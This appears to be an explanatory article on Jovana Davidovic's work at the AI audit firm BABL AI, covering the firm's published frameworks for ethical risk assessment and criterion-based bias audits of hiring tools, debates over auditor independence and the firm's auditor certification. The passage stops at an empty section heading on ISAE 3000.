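# Jovana Davidovic's role at BABL AI and her views on third-party AI auditing

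## Davidovic's role at BABL AI and the work the firm does

Jovana Davidovic is a philosopher at the University of Iowa who works mainly on the ethics of war and on international law. She is a co-founder and the Chief Ethics Officer of BABL AI, a company that audits artificial intelligence systems, advises organisations on how to use them and trains people to audit them. With the company's founder, Shea Brown, and a few colleagues, she has published papers on how to examine algorithms that make or influence decisions about people.

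In hiring, the standard example, an employer who buys software to rank job applicants usually cannot see how it scores them, and the applicants see even less. Unless somebody else checks the tool, both depend on the vendor's word that it is accurate and fair. AI auditing is an attempt to make that check a regular professional service, with stated criteria and rules about who may do it. Much of it comes from financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines a company's books so that investors and the public can rely on them.

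### Davidovic, Brown and the company

Davidovic came to algorithms from just war theory. Her University of Iowa faculty page, *Jovana Davidovic*, lists work since 2008 on humanitarian intervention, refugees, the International Criminal Court and proportionality in war, as well as a 2021 article on algorithm audits with Brown and the philosopher Ali Hasan. She has secondary appointments at Iowa's law school and its Center for Human Rights. She is also a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), and her biography there lists a fellowship at the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership. Outside BABL AI, she also consults and is a senior associate at the advisory firm Principia. According to the firm's profile, *Jovana Davidovic*, she has led ethical risk assessments for biotechnology and education companies and for the military.

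Brown is an astrophysicist by training who also teaches at Iowa. According to Gutu in the podcast interview *Algorithmic Auditing... it's Not Rocket Science, it's Astrophysics*, he used AI on astronomical data and founded BABL AI after repeatedly coming across biased systems. BABL AI's *About Us* page lists him as founder and chief executive and Davidovic as one of three co-founders.

BABL AI says that since 2018 it has audited and certified AI systems, consulted on responsible AI and taught online courses. In spring 2026 its website still listed all three services. It offered audits against the EU AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act, New York City's hiring law and several voluntary standards, and its courses included a certification for AI auditors. The firm specialises in hiring software. Brown (2026), in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, describes a particular focus on New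 York's Local Law 144, which requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. He writes that most engagements take five to eight weeks.

Werner (2026), BABL AI's communications manager, writes in *BABL AI Ethics Chief Awarded $1M Grant* that Davidovic leads the firm's ethics advisory practice, which helps organisations in healthcare, insurance, finance and government build and evaluate AI systems. *BABL AI Ethics Chief Featured in Iowa Magazine* (Werner, 2026), published the same day, describes her as leading the "ethics and risk practices" and adds defence to the list of sectors. Neither notice mentions her carrying out audits or signing audit opinions, and the team page lists four other people as AI auditors.

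### Who evaluates, and for whom

Advising and auditing differ in who examines a system and who is supposed to rely on the result. Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants.

If the company's own data scientists compare how often the tool recommends men and women for interview, that is a first-party assessment. It can be careful and honest, and they know the system better than anyone. But because they work for the company, outsiders have little reason to take their findings on trust.

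The company might instead hire outside specialists to look for ways the tool could treat applicants unfairly and to suggest fixes. This is a second-party assessment. The specialists bring a fresh perspective, but they work for the vendor as advisers and may help redesign the tool they examined.

A third-party audit, also called an external audit, is an evaluation by an independent outsider for the benefit of people other than the vendor, such as employers thinking of buying the tool, applicants, or a regulator. The auditor holds the tool to criteria that the vendor (the auditee) cannot change to suit itself, and does not help fix what fails. Even if all three evaluators ran the same comparison of men and women on the same data and got the same figures, an employer would have more reason to believe the third-party auditor.

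Assurance is the professional opinion that such an independent evaluator gives, based on evidence, on whether a claim meets stated criteria. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) describes this relation between a claim, the evidence and an independent opinion as the core of a financial audit, and he thinks it carries over to AI. The claim has to be specific. An auditor cannot give an opinion on whether a ranking tool is fair, but can give one on whether it selects applicants from different groups at rates within a defined tolerance. The auditor's report offers a reasoned opinion, not a guarantee. Brown also points out that either a regulator or the vendor itself may commission the work, so a vendor's fee does not by itself turn a third-party audit into a second-party assessment.

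### The 2022 paper on assessments

In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (September 2022), Davidovic and four co-authors described how the BABL AI team had been working with clients, drawing on four years of advising companies and assessing their systems for ethical risk. Her co-authors were Hasan, Brown, Benjamin Lange of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and Mitt Regan of Georgetown University. The firm lists Hasan, Lange and Regan as senior advisors, so this is an account by insiders. Davidovic argues jointly with the other four throughout the paper.

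They begin by defining their terms, following a taxonomy that Brown had written with R. Carrier the year before. In their usage, an audit is independent, applies transparent rules or laws, serves someone other than the organisation under review, and ends in a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. An "assurance" differs from an audit in that it gives a graded result, such as a score, and may rest on principles without legal force, such as the OECD's AI Principles. (Brown's later writing uses "assurance" in the broader professional sense given above.) An assessment is not independent. Insiders or hired outsiders carry it out as a service to the organisation, and it usually leads to recommendations. A note in the published version of *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* mentions one hybrid that the taxonomy allows, an "internal audit" by a unit that works independently inside the organisation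 but still on its behalf.

Most of the paper concerns the ethical risk assessment, which asks how the use of an algorithm could damage the rights and interests of anyone it affects. The authors present its division into two stages as one of their contributions. In the identification stage, which comes first, assessors list possible harms without judging them, so that none is left out merely because someone thought it far-fetched. For the ranking tool, they would read research and press reports about similar products, then talk to recruiters, developers, support staff and applicants. Applicants matter most because the risk to them is usually the most direct, but the authors warn against assuming that every other risk follows from theirs.

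Prioritisation comes second. The assessors trace each risk to the feature of the product that drives it, and ask whether the product needs that feature. If the ranking tool gives weight to applicants' hobbies, and hobbies turn out to stand in for social class, the vendor can probably drop them and lose little. The assessors then estimate an expected risk for each type of harm:

expected risk = magnitude of the harm × likelihood of its occurring

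They repeat the estimate for the closest alternative that uses no AI, here a recruiter reading the CVs. The comparison matters because recruiters are biased too, and the tool may make fewer unfair decisions than they do. But the total is not the only consideration. They give the example of self-driving cars, which might hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do but still cause significant harm if the people they hit are disproportionately people of colour.

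The formula looks more exact than it is. The paper has no scale for comparing a lost job with an invasion of privacy, so assessors must rank harms by their own judgement, and two competent teams could rank them differently. That is tolerable in advice to a client, who can dispute the ranking, but it would be much harder to defend in an audit, where the verdict is supposed to follow from the criteria.

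The team also carries out a narrower, technical bias assessment. It first agrees with the client which algorithms and datasets to examine and which results to publish. It then carries out the ethical risk assessment, which may turn up new things to test, after which the scope is fixed. The stated aim is to preserve "some level of independence". The team then tests for bias, partly by running its own tests and partly by checking the client's.

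The order reflects the paper's main methodological claim, that nobody can decide what to measure before knowing what could go wrong. A ranking tool can recommend weak candidates (false positives) or reject strong ones (false negatives). Which error matters more depends on the job. False positives are a serious worry in medicine or engineering, while a higher rate of false negatives for one racial group is a worry in any job. The test data should ideally be real CVs from likely applicants who have stated their own race and gender, but small vendors seldom have such data. In that case, according to the paper, synthetic data is acceptable if it targets specific failures identified in the risk assessment. The test results are then used to revise the ranking of harms.

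They acknowledge that their team was too small to have different people assemble the test data and run the tests. Ideally these roles are separate, because adding or removing a few records can change the result when a dataset is small. They instead fixed the dataset before testing and adopted a formal rule against changing it afterwards without deliberating again and documenting it.

In the authors' experience with clients, harm to users often came from misunderstandings that clear, timely communication could have prevented. Most people ignore long disclosures, so the paper recommends training for staff and sometimes for users as well. It also recommends giving an officer or committee within the organisation formal responsibility for AI ethics. It warns that an assessment "may come to nothing" if the client's departments do not cooperate or its senior managers are not committed to acting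 on the findings.

This is useful, but it is only testimony. Confidentiality agreements kept the authors from describing any real assessment, and their examples are constructed. The paper does not report how many clients the team had, how many followed its recommendations, or whether any product became fairer as a result.

### Why the authors favoured second-party work in 2022

Under the paper's definitions, an audit needs settled criteria, and in 2022 few laws or agreed standards dealt specifically with algorithms. Second-party assessments could go ahead without them. They could also examine harms that no law yet covered, adapt to the product, and prepare a client for future rules. The authors concluded that such assessments were "currently the primary mechanisms" for analysing the social impacts of AI systems. They expected assessments to remain important once audits became routine, partly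 because what assessors learn can help improve audit criteria. They also conceded that an assessment, even a published one, does not give outsiders the independence and objectivity of a third-party audit.

This is a persuasive description of a market without rules. It was also convenient for the authors, who sold second-party assessments. They disclosed this in their conflict-of-interest statement, which describes BABL AI as "a consultancy" working on AI governance, risk and bias assessments, and corporate training. The list does not include audits, although the firm later claimed to have been auditing since 2018. This suggests that its early work was mostly advisory.

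By 2026 Brown was calling the company "an independent AI assurance firm". The change matters because an assurance firm has to be independent of the organisation it reports on, while a consultancy works for its client, and BABL AI still sells consulting. Part of the 2022 reasoning remains, though. Brown wrote in May 2026 that most criteria for auditing AI systems are still developed separately for each engagement, and he called the shortage of suitable criteria the field's central problem.

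### Talks and interviews

Davidovic speaks in public fairly often, but published accounts of her talks contain very little about auditing. The most promising talk was a panel on technology with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein at the McCain Conference in Annapolis in April 2024. Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Chief Ethics Officer Attends Conference on Effects of AI*, reports that they discussed democracy in the digital age, AI and regulation, but does not give her position on any of them. Three episodes of the Stockdale Center's podcast the same winter were about education. Werner (2024), in *BABL AI’s Chief Ethics Officer Discusses AI’s Impact on Education with RadioStockdale*, mentions personalised learning, automated grading and the use of student data, with bias and privacy among the risks. The last episode was about plagiarism.

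The *Iowa Magazine* profile of early 2026 was about AI in war. The firm's report of Davidovic's comments includes one remark relevant to its business. She said that most organisations understand the risks of AI and are therefore keen to have an ethical framework for using it. Her remark concerns the demand for advice and doesn't address whether those organisations would welcome an independent auditor.

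Davidovic's military research deals more directly with oversight. She co-leads a three-year project at PRIO on managing the ethical risks of AI-enabled weapons, from development and testing through procurement to deployment. The Research Council of Norway funds the project with a grant of about $1 million (Zaluska, 2025). In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents built on language models defeat existing requirements for human judgement in the use of force. She calls for new methods of testing and technical oversight but does not propose third-party audits.

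Brown provides most of the firm's regular commentary on auditing, writing its long posts on method and hosting its podcast. Davidovic's recorded views on auditing are in the 2022 article and the 2021 and 2024 audit frameworks, which she wrote with Brown and others.

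## How the proposed audits work

Davidovic has co-written two methods for auditing algorithms, published in 2021 and 2024. In the first, the auditor looks for any way a system could harm people and reports what turns up. BABL AI's audits now follow the second, in which the auditor compares a company's evidence with a fixed list of conditions and gives a verdict.

### The 2021 framework

*The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021), a short commentary in *Big Data & Society* with Davidovic as corresponding author, describes the earlier method. In *Algorithm Auditing Framework* (2021), Brown recalls that when the three of them first faced the prospect of auditing an algorithm, about three years earlier, they found plenty of principles but no method for putting them into practice, so they made one. He calls the published version "very incomplete".

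The paper defines an ethical audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders, meaning anyone the algorithm's use could affect. The audit must also identify the features or situations that cause the harm. The definition leaves out benefits because regulators mainly want to find and limit harms. It does not require an independent auditor, so under the firm's later terminology much of this work would count as assessment rather than auditing.

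The auditor starts with the purpose of the audit. A regulator may want to know whether a bank's lending algorithm meets legal standards. A vendor or buyer may want to reduce ethical and reputational risks. Members of the public may want a general ethical assessment before they vote, invest or deal with a company.

The auditor next examines the context in which people build, sell and use the algorithm. This includes who deploys it and what they think it is for, whether a person reviews its outputs, and how often the developer updates it. The auditor also asks how well the training data represent the people it will score, and what harms human decision-makers were already causing in the same role. The authors thought earlier proposals had neglected this step. Much of the damage from a loan-risk tool, for instance, may come from how a loan officer uses the score, so two technically identical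 algorithms can get very different results.

After establishing the context, the auditor lists the stakeholders and their interests. The paper's running example is a fictitious program that grades students' essays. Its stakeholders include students, parents, teachers, the school, the vendor and the education regulator. Society at large belongs on almost every list. The auditor also has to consider differences within each group, because a program may treat students of colour differently from their classmates.

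Separately, the auditor examines the algorithm itself on 13 metrics, which the authors sort into five categories:

| Category | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Bias | Statistical bias; societal bias |
| Effectiveness | How accurate the results are; whether trivial changes to the input alter them; whether the algorithm takes in only the data it needs |
| Transparency | Whether people can find out how the algorithm is built; why it gave a particular result; that somebody is using it at all; what happens to their data ("transparency of data use and collection") |
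| Direct impacts | Whether somebody could abuse the algorithm; whether using it violates people's legal rights |
| Security and access | Who can operate the algorithm; who can get at its data |

Statistical bias is a gap between the algorithm's estimates and the true values, as when everyone gets a lower credit score than they should. Societal bias is an advantage or disadvantage for some group that reflects a bias already present in society. Smartphone data, for example, over-represent people who can afford a smartphone. In these audits, the algorithm includes how people feed it data and act on its output. If a landlord's software rejects every application below a certain score, the auditor asks how that cutoff was chosen and justified, and tests whether small changes to it affect richer and poorer applicants differently.

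The auditor scores these metrics without asking whom a bad score would hurt. The auditor then addresses that question in the relevancy matrix, a grid with interests on one side and metrics on the other, by rating in each cell how much a poor performance on that metric could threaten that interest. Brown (2021), in *The Algorithm Audit*, a post on the journal's blog, explains that separating the descriptive question from the normative one forces the auditor to consider each stakeholder explicitly. According to the paper, the separation also allows different teams to work on the two halves and an auditor to reuse parts of the analysis for similar products.

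### Scoring an essay grader

The paper gives a small example matrix for the essay grader, with two student interests and two metrics. The relevance ratings below come from the paper, but the scores for graders A and B are invented because the paper gives no metric scores for this example. A high score means the program does well.

| Student's interest | Metric | Relevance | Grader A (invented score) | Grader B (invented score) |
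|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Societal bias | Low | High | Low |
| Privacy | Transparency of data use and collection | High | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | Societal bias | High | High | Low |
| Non-discrimination | Transparency of data use and collection | Medium | Low | High |

Suppose grader A treats all groups alike, but its vendor keeps students' essays and doesn't tell them what it does with them. The auditor writes each result as a pair, the metric score and then its relevance. For privacy and transparency, grader A gets (low, high), a poor score on a highly relevant metric, so the auditor flags a likely harm to students' privacy. For non-discrimination, the same secrecy results in (low, medium), which is a weaker warning because the metric is less relevant.

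Grader B is open about its data but marks down essays by students from poorer families. This bias hardly affects their privacy, so the pair for privacy is (low, low) and the auditor does not flag it. The pair for non-discrimination is (low, high), which the auditor does flag.

The next step depends on the audit's purpose. A regulator would look for (low, high) pairs only among the interests it has authority to protect, while a company managing its risks would want a detailed explanation of every such pair. Someone making a general ethical assessment might reject the program for doing badly on almost any metric that matters to them.

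The example also shows how much the ratings depend on the auditor's judgement. Brown and colleagues rate the relevance of transparency to non-discrimination as medium because the vendor might use students' data to update the program and so compound its bias. Another auditor could rate it low, objecting that the updating causes the harm whether or not students know about it. Brown and colleagues want a written justification for every rating in a detailed audit, which would reveal such disagreements but not settle them. A full matrix would also be large, since seven groups of stakeholders with three interests each would require 273 ratings.

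The authors acknowledge most of the gaps. Every score needs a standard rubric, but they supply none, so one auditor may score as "low" what another scores as "medium". They also admit that the two direct-impact metrics break the scheme's separation between metrics and interests, because an auditor cannot decide whether a use of the algorithm infringes people's rights without considering those rights. They keep both because these metrics catch some of the most blatant abuses. They set aside the questions of who should perform audits and how regulators would organise them, which is a serious omission for a method that depends so heavily on judgement.

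### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) starts from a law or standard instead of a survey of possible harms. Khoa Lam, Benjamin Lange and Borhane Blili-Hamelin contributed equally and are listed before Davidovic, Brown and Hasan. A BABL AI company notice with the same title (2024) credits Lam, Lange and Blili-Hamelin with leading the work. The paper is therefore weaker evidence of Davidovic's own thinking than the 2021 commentary.

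All six authors worked for BABL AI, which had used the method for bias audits in New York since 2022. They acknowledge a business interest in the wide adoption of audits. The 2021 paper declared no conflicts of interest, although its three authors listed the firm among their affiliations.

In a criterion audit, an independent external auditor determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a published standard. The auditor checks the system against a set of criteria, all of which it must satisfy. Each criterion must be clear enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence.

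The authors require audits to have four features. The criteria must be standardised and public, so that readers know what the auditor checked. The purpose must be to measure compliance or give assurance against the chosen framework. The auditors need standardised training and accreditation. The results must be at least partly public, with some allowance for security and trade secrets.

BABL AI meets the demand for openness by printing its criteria in full in its published audits. So far, though, those criteria are standard mainly within the firm. Brown describes the current criteria as proprietary, and Lam and colleagues acknowledge that no set of criteria has yet been widely adopted.

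For the CV-ranking tool of the earlier example, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Scoping: through a questionnaire or interviews, the auditor learns what the tool does and whether anyone has tested it for bias.
2. Documentation: the vendor submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor can ask for more documents or interview staff, and then forms an initial opinion.
3. Verification: the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs or watching the vendor's staff repeat a calculation, and reaches a final opinion.
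4. Publication: the auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The vendor may see a draft, but only to point out factual errors or material omissions.
5. Certification: the tool receives a certificate that states whether it passed or failed.

This leaves more room for judgement than a checklist would. Suppose a vendor's risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor who reads it should tell the colleague examining the bias figures, who can then ask whether the vendor's metric accounts for page position.

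In practice the last two steps seem to work differently. BABL AI explains in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the UK government's website, that it questions prospective clients before an audit to see whether they have done enough testing, and gives guidance to those who have not. The firm can give an opinion of "Fail", but according to the method statement in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), an audit of an interviewing tool made by Eightfold AI, if the auditee passes, the auditor drafts the report and certifies the system. Readers of the published reports therefore cannot tell how many vendors failed or gave up.

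### Who does the testing

Lam and colleagues allow auditors to gather evidence in two ways. In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the model or, for a risk assessment, talks to the people it affects. In indirect verification, the vendor does this work and the auditor judges its quality. The authors also permit a mixture, but they based their procedure and their criteria for New York's hiring law on indirect verification, although the law did not require it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

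The authors prefer indirect verification, in which the vendor runs the tests and the auditor judges them, partly because it is more efficient for large audits. They also argue that it may protect the auditor's independence, because auditors who have run the tests themselves may lack the critical distance to judge how rigorous those tests were.

This is a real concern, and it resembles the rule that accountants should not audit books they have kept themselves, but the comparison is limited. An auditor who tests a hiring tool has a stake in having tested it competently, which a second auditor could review, but no stake in the tool itself. Under indirect verification, the auditor may well judge the test more impartially, but the test itself is less impartial because the party with the most to gain from a pass chooses its data, settings and form.

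The accounting profession does not treat an auditor's own measurements as a breach of independence either. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance outside financial accounts, covers both approaches. The British edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), defines an attestation engagement as one in which somebody other than the auditor does the measuring, and a direct engagement as one in which the auditor does it. Independence rules apply to both. However, the standard's detailed requirements are for attestation, and auditors who do their own measuring must adapt them, which is a point in favour of indirect verification.

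Lam and colleagues concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping, in which an auditor approves whatever the client submits. BABL AI warns more bluntly in its case study that a client may lie, conceal problems or alter its test results "in ways we can't detect". The reasons it gives there for its approach include lower cost and less liability for the auditors, but not independence.

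BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) concerns software that watches job candidates through their webcams and flags possible cheating. HackerRank tested it on a public collection of face photographs from Flickr. The software flagged so few photographs that every group had a selection rate of 1.000. With so few flags, the test could reveal little about differences between groups, and the photographs may have been easier for the software to analyze than webcam pictures taken in poor light. The report also quotes HackerRank as saying it sampled 100 images per category, but the results table lists at least 2,000 for each combination of race and gender, and the report does not explain the difference. The system passed the audit, though Brown, the lead auditor, warned that the data were limited in amount and quality.

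In its June 2026 audit of Eightfold, BABL AI examined software that interviews candidates by voice, transcribes their answers and scores the transcript. For gender, Eightfold had real data on 1,250 men and 395 women, who scored almost equally well. It had too little data on race, so it had a language model play the candidates in synthetic interviews, with personas such as "anxious" and "evasive". Only the candidate's name indicated race, so the test can show at most whether the software reacts to names, not whether it transcribes some accents less accurately. The tool passed every section of the audit. BABL AI drew special attention to the synthetic data and warned of higher uncertainty, but did not modify its opinion.

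The auditors put the weaknesses in writing, so these audits were not crude rubber stamps. An auditor who designed the test could have chosen a harder one, for instance with recordings of speakers with different accents, though a direct assessment would not have supplied the missing data on race.

The test also differed from real use because Eightfold used the default interview questions and scoring criteria, while its customers can change the criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI models, describes a similar problem called "configuration drift", in which an audit of one set-up may provide little information about another. A direct assessment would have the same problem unless the auditor tested several set-ups.

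On balance, the independence argument does not justify relying on indirect verification alone. An auditor could check the vendor's work and also run a few tests of its own choosing, which the 2024 paper allows, and still keep most of the efficiency of indirect verification. By April 2026 Brown was calling direct engagements "more thorough" and recommending them to organisations that need to convince a regulator or a large customer. Davidovic's only position on record is the joint one from 2024.

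### From an open evaluation to a verdict

The 2021 method cannot produce a pass or a fail because it has no pass mark. It produces a collection of pairs, and readers decide which of them matter. The 2024 method produces a verdict because its criteria form a single test:

compliant = criterion 1 met *and* criterion 2 met *and* … *and* criterion *n* met

Lam and colleagues argue that an external audit needs an outcome of this kind so that others can act on it. An employer choosing a hiring tool can use a pass or a fail more easily than 273 ratings. Lam and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as an example of a "qualitative assessment", although three of them had called it an audit. *Independent evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, records one commenter's view that audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question if auditors could be liable for false assurance.

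The 2021 method has no pass mark, so it gives a regulator little to enforce. A vendor can dispute a "low" rating as one auditor's opinion, and two products are hard to compare unless their auditors used the same rubric.

The 2024 method misses whatever the chosen law or standard leaves out. If the criteria for the two invented essay graders came from a bias law, grader A could pass despite its secrecy about students' data, because the audit would not check for privacy problems. The authors accept this dependence. They warn that very broad requirements may change nothing and very restrictive ones may reduce the audit to box-ticking. They also note that companies could study the public criteria to game them.

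The new method keeps part of the 2021 method, but the vendor now does that work, and the auditor checks that it exists and meets the criteria. The glossary of the 2026 Eightfold report calls this work a "risk assessment" and defines it in almost the same words that Brown and colleagues had used to define an audit. The 2024 criteria still required vendors to consider each risk from the viewpoints of several affected groups. The criteria in the Eightfold report require vendors to identify the affected stakeholders and provide severity and likelihood scores, which is easier to do and to check.

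A verdict can also sound firmer than the evidence behind it. In *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026), which covers another of its products, Eightfold AI announces "We passed" near the top of the page, but it also publishes the figures for every group. According to those figures, the company knew the candidate's race in about 15.4 million records and excluded another 85.6 million in which race was unknown. The racial comparison thus covers roughly 15% of the records, and the audit could not show whether the remaining candidates fared differently.

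## Who may audit, and how auditors should be trained and certified

A pass such as Eightfold's means little unless readers can trust the auditor who gave it. In the 2024 paper, Lam and colleagues, including Davidovic, require auditors to be independent of the auditee and to have standardised training. They also explain why auditors who take independence seriously may be at a disadvantage in the market.

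### Two routes to independence

On their account, an auditor can be independent in two ways. It can have no contract with the auditee, like a government inspector in a food factory, or it can accept the auditee's fee for the audit under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Financial auditors are normally paid by the auditee, and so is BABL AI when a vendor hires it.

In *Going pro?*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve the term "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the auditee. They class an auditor paid by the vendor as a second party, however strict its safeguards, though they add that the line is often unclear in practice. By this definition, much of what BABL AI sells as third-party auditing is second-party auditing.

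### Opinion shopping

The argument about the market starts from the point that little stops an auditor from making its audits easy to pass. Suppose the vendor of a CV-ranking tool has offers from two firms. One wants fresh test data and refuses to audit anyone it has advised, while the other will accept the figures the vendor already has. A vendor that mainly wants a pass has good reason to choose the second firm, a practice accountants call opinion shopping.

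If enough vendors choose this way, the strict firm loses clients. Any independence rule it has adopted beyond the legal minimum becomes what Lam and colleagues call "a business risk". Auditors therefore have an incentive to do only what the law requires, even where that is too little. The result can be "audit-washing", in which an audit distracts from, or even excuses, the harms it was supposed to prevent.

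The authors argue from incentives, drawing on their work under New York's hiring law. They do not report how many vendors shopped around for an auditor or which firms lost business. They also have an interest in the argument, since a firm that considers itself stricter than its rivals gains if the law forces those rivals to raise their standards. But the same incentives act on BABL AI, so the argument also gives readers a reason to doubt its audits, which few companies do with their own product.

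The authors contrast AI auditing with finance, where they see two hundred years of history behind strong independence rules. This gives finance too much credit. Congress barred US auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit only in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from the company.

### Safeguards for a firm that audits, advises and trains

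The 2024 paper lists possible safeguards without ranking them:

- a ban on selling other services to auditees
- legal liability for auditors who give false assurance
- standard audit criteria
- professional standards for auditors
- intermediaries that make sure regulators receive accurate data from large online platforms
- government selection of auditors

The ban on cross-selling is the most awkward for BABL AI. An auditor that hopes to win a consulting contract from a vendor next year has a reason to pass it this year, and one that has already advised the vendor may end up judging its own advice. BABL AI could keep all its businesses under such a ban if no client bought both an audit and advice. In their ethics statement, the authors disclose that the firm is for-profit and that they write as both consultants and auditors, but not whether it ever advises and audits the same client.

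Two of the firm's practices still come close to a conflict of interest. It gives guidance to prospective audit clients whose testing falls short. It also aims its courses partly at compliance staff in companies with high-risk AI, according to BABL AI's *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program* page. Its auditors could therefore end up checking a risk assessment by someone the firm taught to write one. A general course is a much weaker tie than a consulting contract, and disclosing it might be enough.

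BABL AI's About Us page has no conflicts-of-interest policy, but its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) refers to two outside codes, the international code of ethics for accountants and the code of ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit schemes for AI. Bucheli's *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics* requires auditors to report conflicts such as shares in the auditee or a recent job there. An auditor who hides a conflict can lose ForHumanity's credential, whereas BABL AI's handbook describes no procedure for withdrawing its own.

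Government selection is the only safeguard on the list that would stop vendors from choosing their own auditors. A regulator could assign an auditor to each vendor and still charge the vendor for the audit. Liability and standard criteria would make a lenient audit riskier or easier to spot, but vendors could still look for a lenient auditor. The paper mentions government selection only in passing, although it addresses the problem the paper describes most directly.

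### What an auditor needs to know

Lam and colleagues want auditors to combine expertise in the subject with training in how to audit, because even a fixed list of criteria leaves much to judgement. An auditor of a hiring tool may have to decide whether the vendor should have counted interviews or job offers as "selection", whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether the vendor is trying to deceive.

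The subject expertise an auditor needs depends on the audit. Technical tests call for data science, while questions about effects on people call for sociology or normative ethics. Normative ethics is Davidovic's own field, so the paper gives philosophers a recognised job on an audit team. But somebody who understands bias does not necessarily know how to plan an audit, weigh evidence or have a colleague review the work. For these skills the paper draws on finance, which already has standards on audit evidence, the risk of material misstatement and quality management in audit firms. The paper acknowledges that AI auditors in 2024 still learned mostly on the job.

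Groves and colleagues found similar views when they interviewed 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees considered technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management essential. They doubted that any one person would master all three and preferred a team of specialists, which a small firm may struggle to afford. According to BABL AI (2025), Brown was one of the 15, so their agreement is not entirely independent support for the 2024 paper.

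### BABL AI's auditor certification

BABL AI sells its own AI and Algorithm Auditor Certification. Students take five courses:

- AI and machine learning
- risk and impact assessment
- AI governance
- bias testing and statistics
- auditing and assurance

Each takes about a week of full-time study, by the BABL AI handbook's estimate, and students need at least 70% on the quizzes. To become certified auditors, they must also score 70% on a practical project, sign ForHumanity's code, and pass an exam of about 40 questions, which the firm supervises over Zoom. They renew the certification every year through a short exam or further education.

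The sample exam includes a case about software that ranks CVs by how closely their wording matches a job description. Candidates must name a group that could suffer discrimination, identify the feature responsible and explain the mechanism. They then propose a test for it and specify the data and measure they would use. In another question, candidates are given selection rates of 40% for men and 30% for women and must calculate the ratio, which is 0.75. The exam is mostly non-technical. The statistics course is meant to help non-technical auditors talk to specialists, not to replace them.

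BABL AI grants the credential itself. Brown teaches the programme, and Mert Çuhadaroğlu, who manages it, evaluates students and reviews their projects, according to Lunchtime BABLing, the firm's podcast. Davidovic is not listed as a teacher or examiner, but she contributes to the content. The course on risk assessment teaches the firm's own method, and its reading list includes the 2021 and 2022 papers she wrote with Brown, Hasan and others.

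The credential is good evidence that its holder has studied a sensible syllabus and can apply BABL AI's method to a written case. That may be enough for the firm's original purpose of preparing people for its own audit teams. The handbook refers to "base-level skills" for people who will work under a more experienced auditor. But the badge page, BABL AI's *Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor*, gives the level as "Advanced", so an employer who saw only the badge could easily overestimate its holder.

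BABL AI's own certificate gives outsiders limited evidence that its auditors are good. The firm designs the course, sells it, sets the exam and may hire the graduates, so nobody outside has to agree that its standard is high enough. Its website advertises "Independently Certified Auditors" without naming the certifier. The phrase is misleading if it refers to the firm's own certificate.

Other bodies ask for more experience. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, requires candidates for its AI audit credential to already hold an audit or accounting qualification (*Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*). IEEE, the engineering association, checks applicants' work history. BABL AI's courses have no prerequisites, which opens the field to people from philosophy or social science, whom the 2024 paper recommends including on audit teams. But it also means that the certificate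 cannot substitute for experience.

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed mostly favoured certification, but many thought their own organisation should provide it. One interviewee with an interest in certification said that some certificates imply real ability and others "just look nice", and that outsiders can hardly tell the difference. Groves and colleagues also warn that experienced auditors may not bother to get certified, in which case a certificate could come to suggest that its holder is a beginner. They recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, since a general certificate might give somebody false confidence about, say, medical AI.

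### A professional association

A professional association could set a standard that no single audit firm controls. Brown helped to found one, the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA). Werner (2023), in *BABL AI’s CEO, Dr. Shea Brown, helps Establish International Association*, lists Rumman Chowdhury, Gemma Galdón-Clavell and Cathy O'Neil among the other founders, but not Davidovic. The IAAA's aims include certifying auditors and setting shared standards. Werner dates its founding to a conference in November 2022, but Civic Tech Field Guide, in *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)* (2024), dates it to 2024.

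Progress has been slow. In October 2024, BABL AI planned to adopt the IAAA's code of conduct once it was ready. Groves and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the association already offered codes of conduct and training, but in May 2026 Brown described both the code and a scheme for recognising training as still in development. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he is a founding member of the association.

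The group that drew up the IAAA's "body of knowledge" for auditors met other experts in Seville in June 2025. The resulting statement, which appears in A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), lists basic gaps in the field, which lacked consistent terms, professional standards, agreed qualifications and common methods. The signatories promised to develop "minimum viable audit" frameworks for different uses and to involve affected communities in audits. Brown thinks some of what they found missing already exists.

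### The case for ISAE 3000

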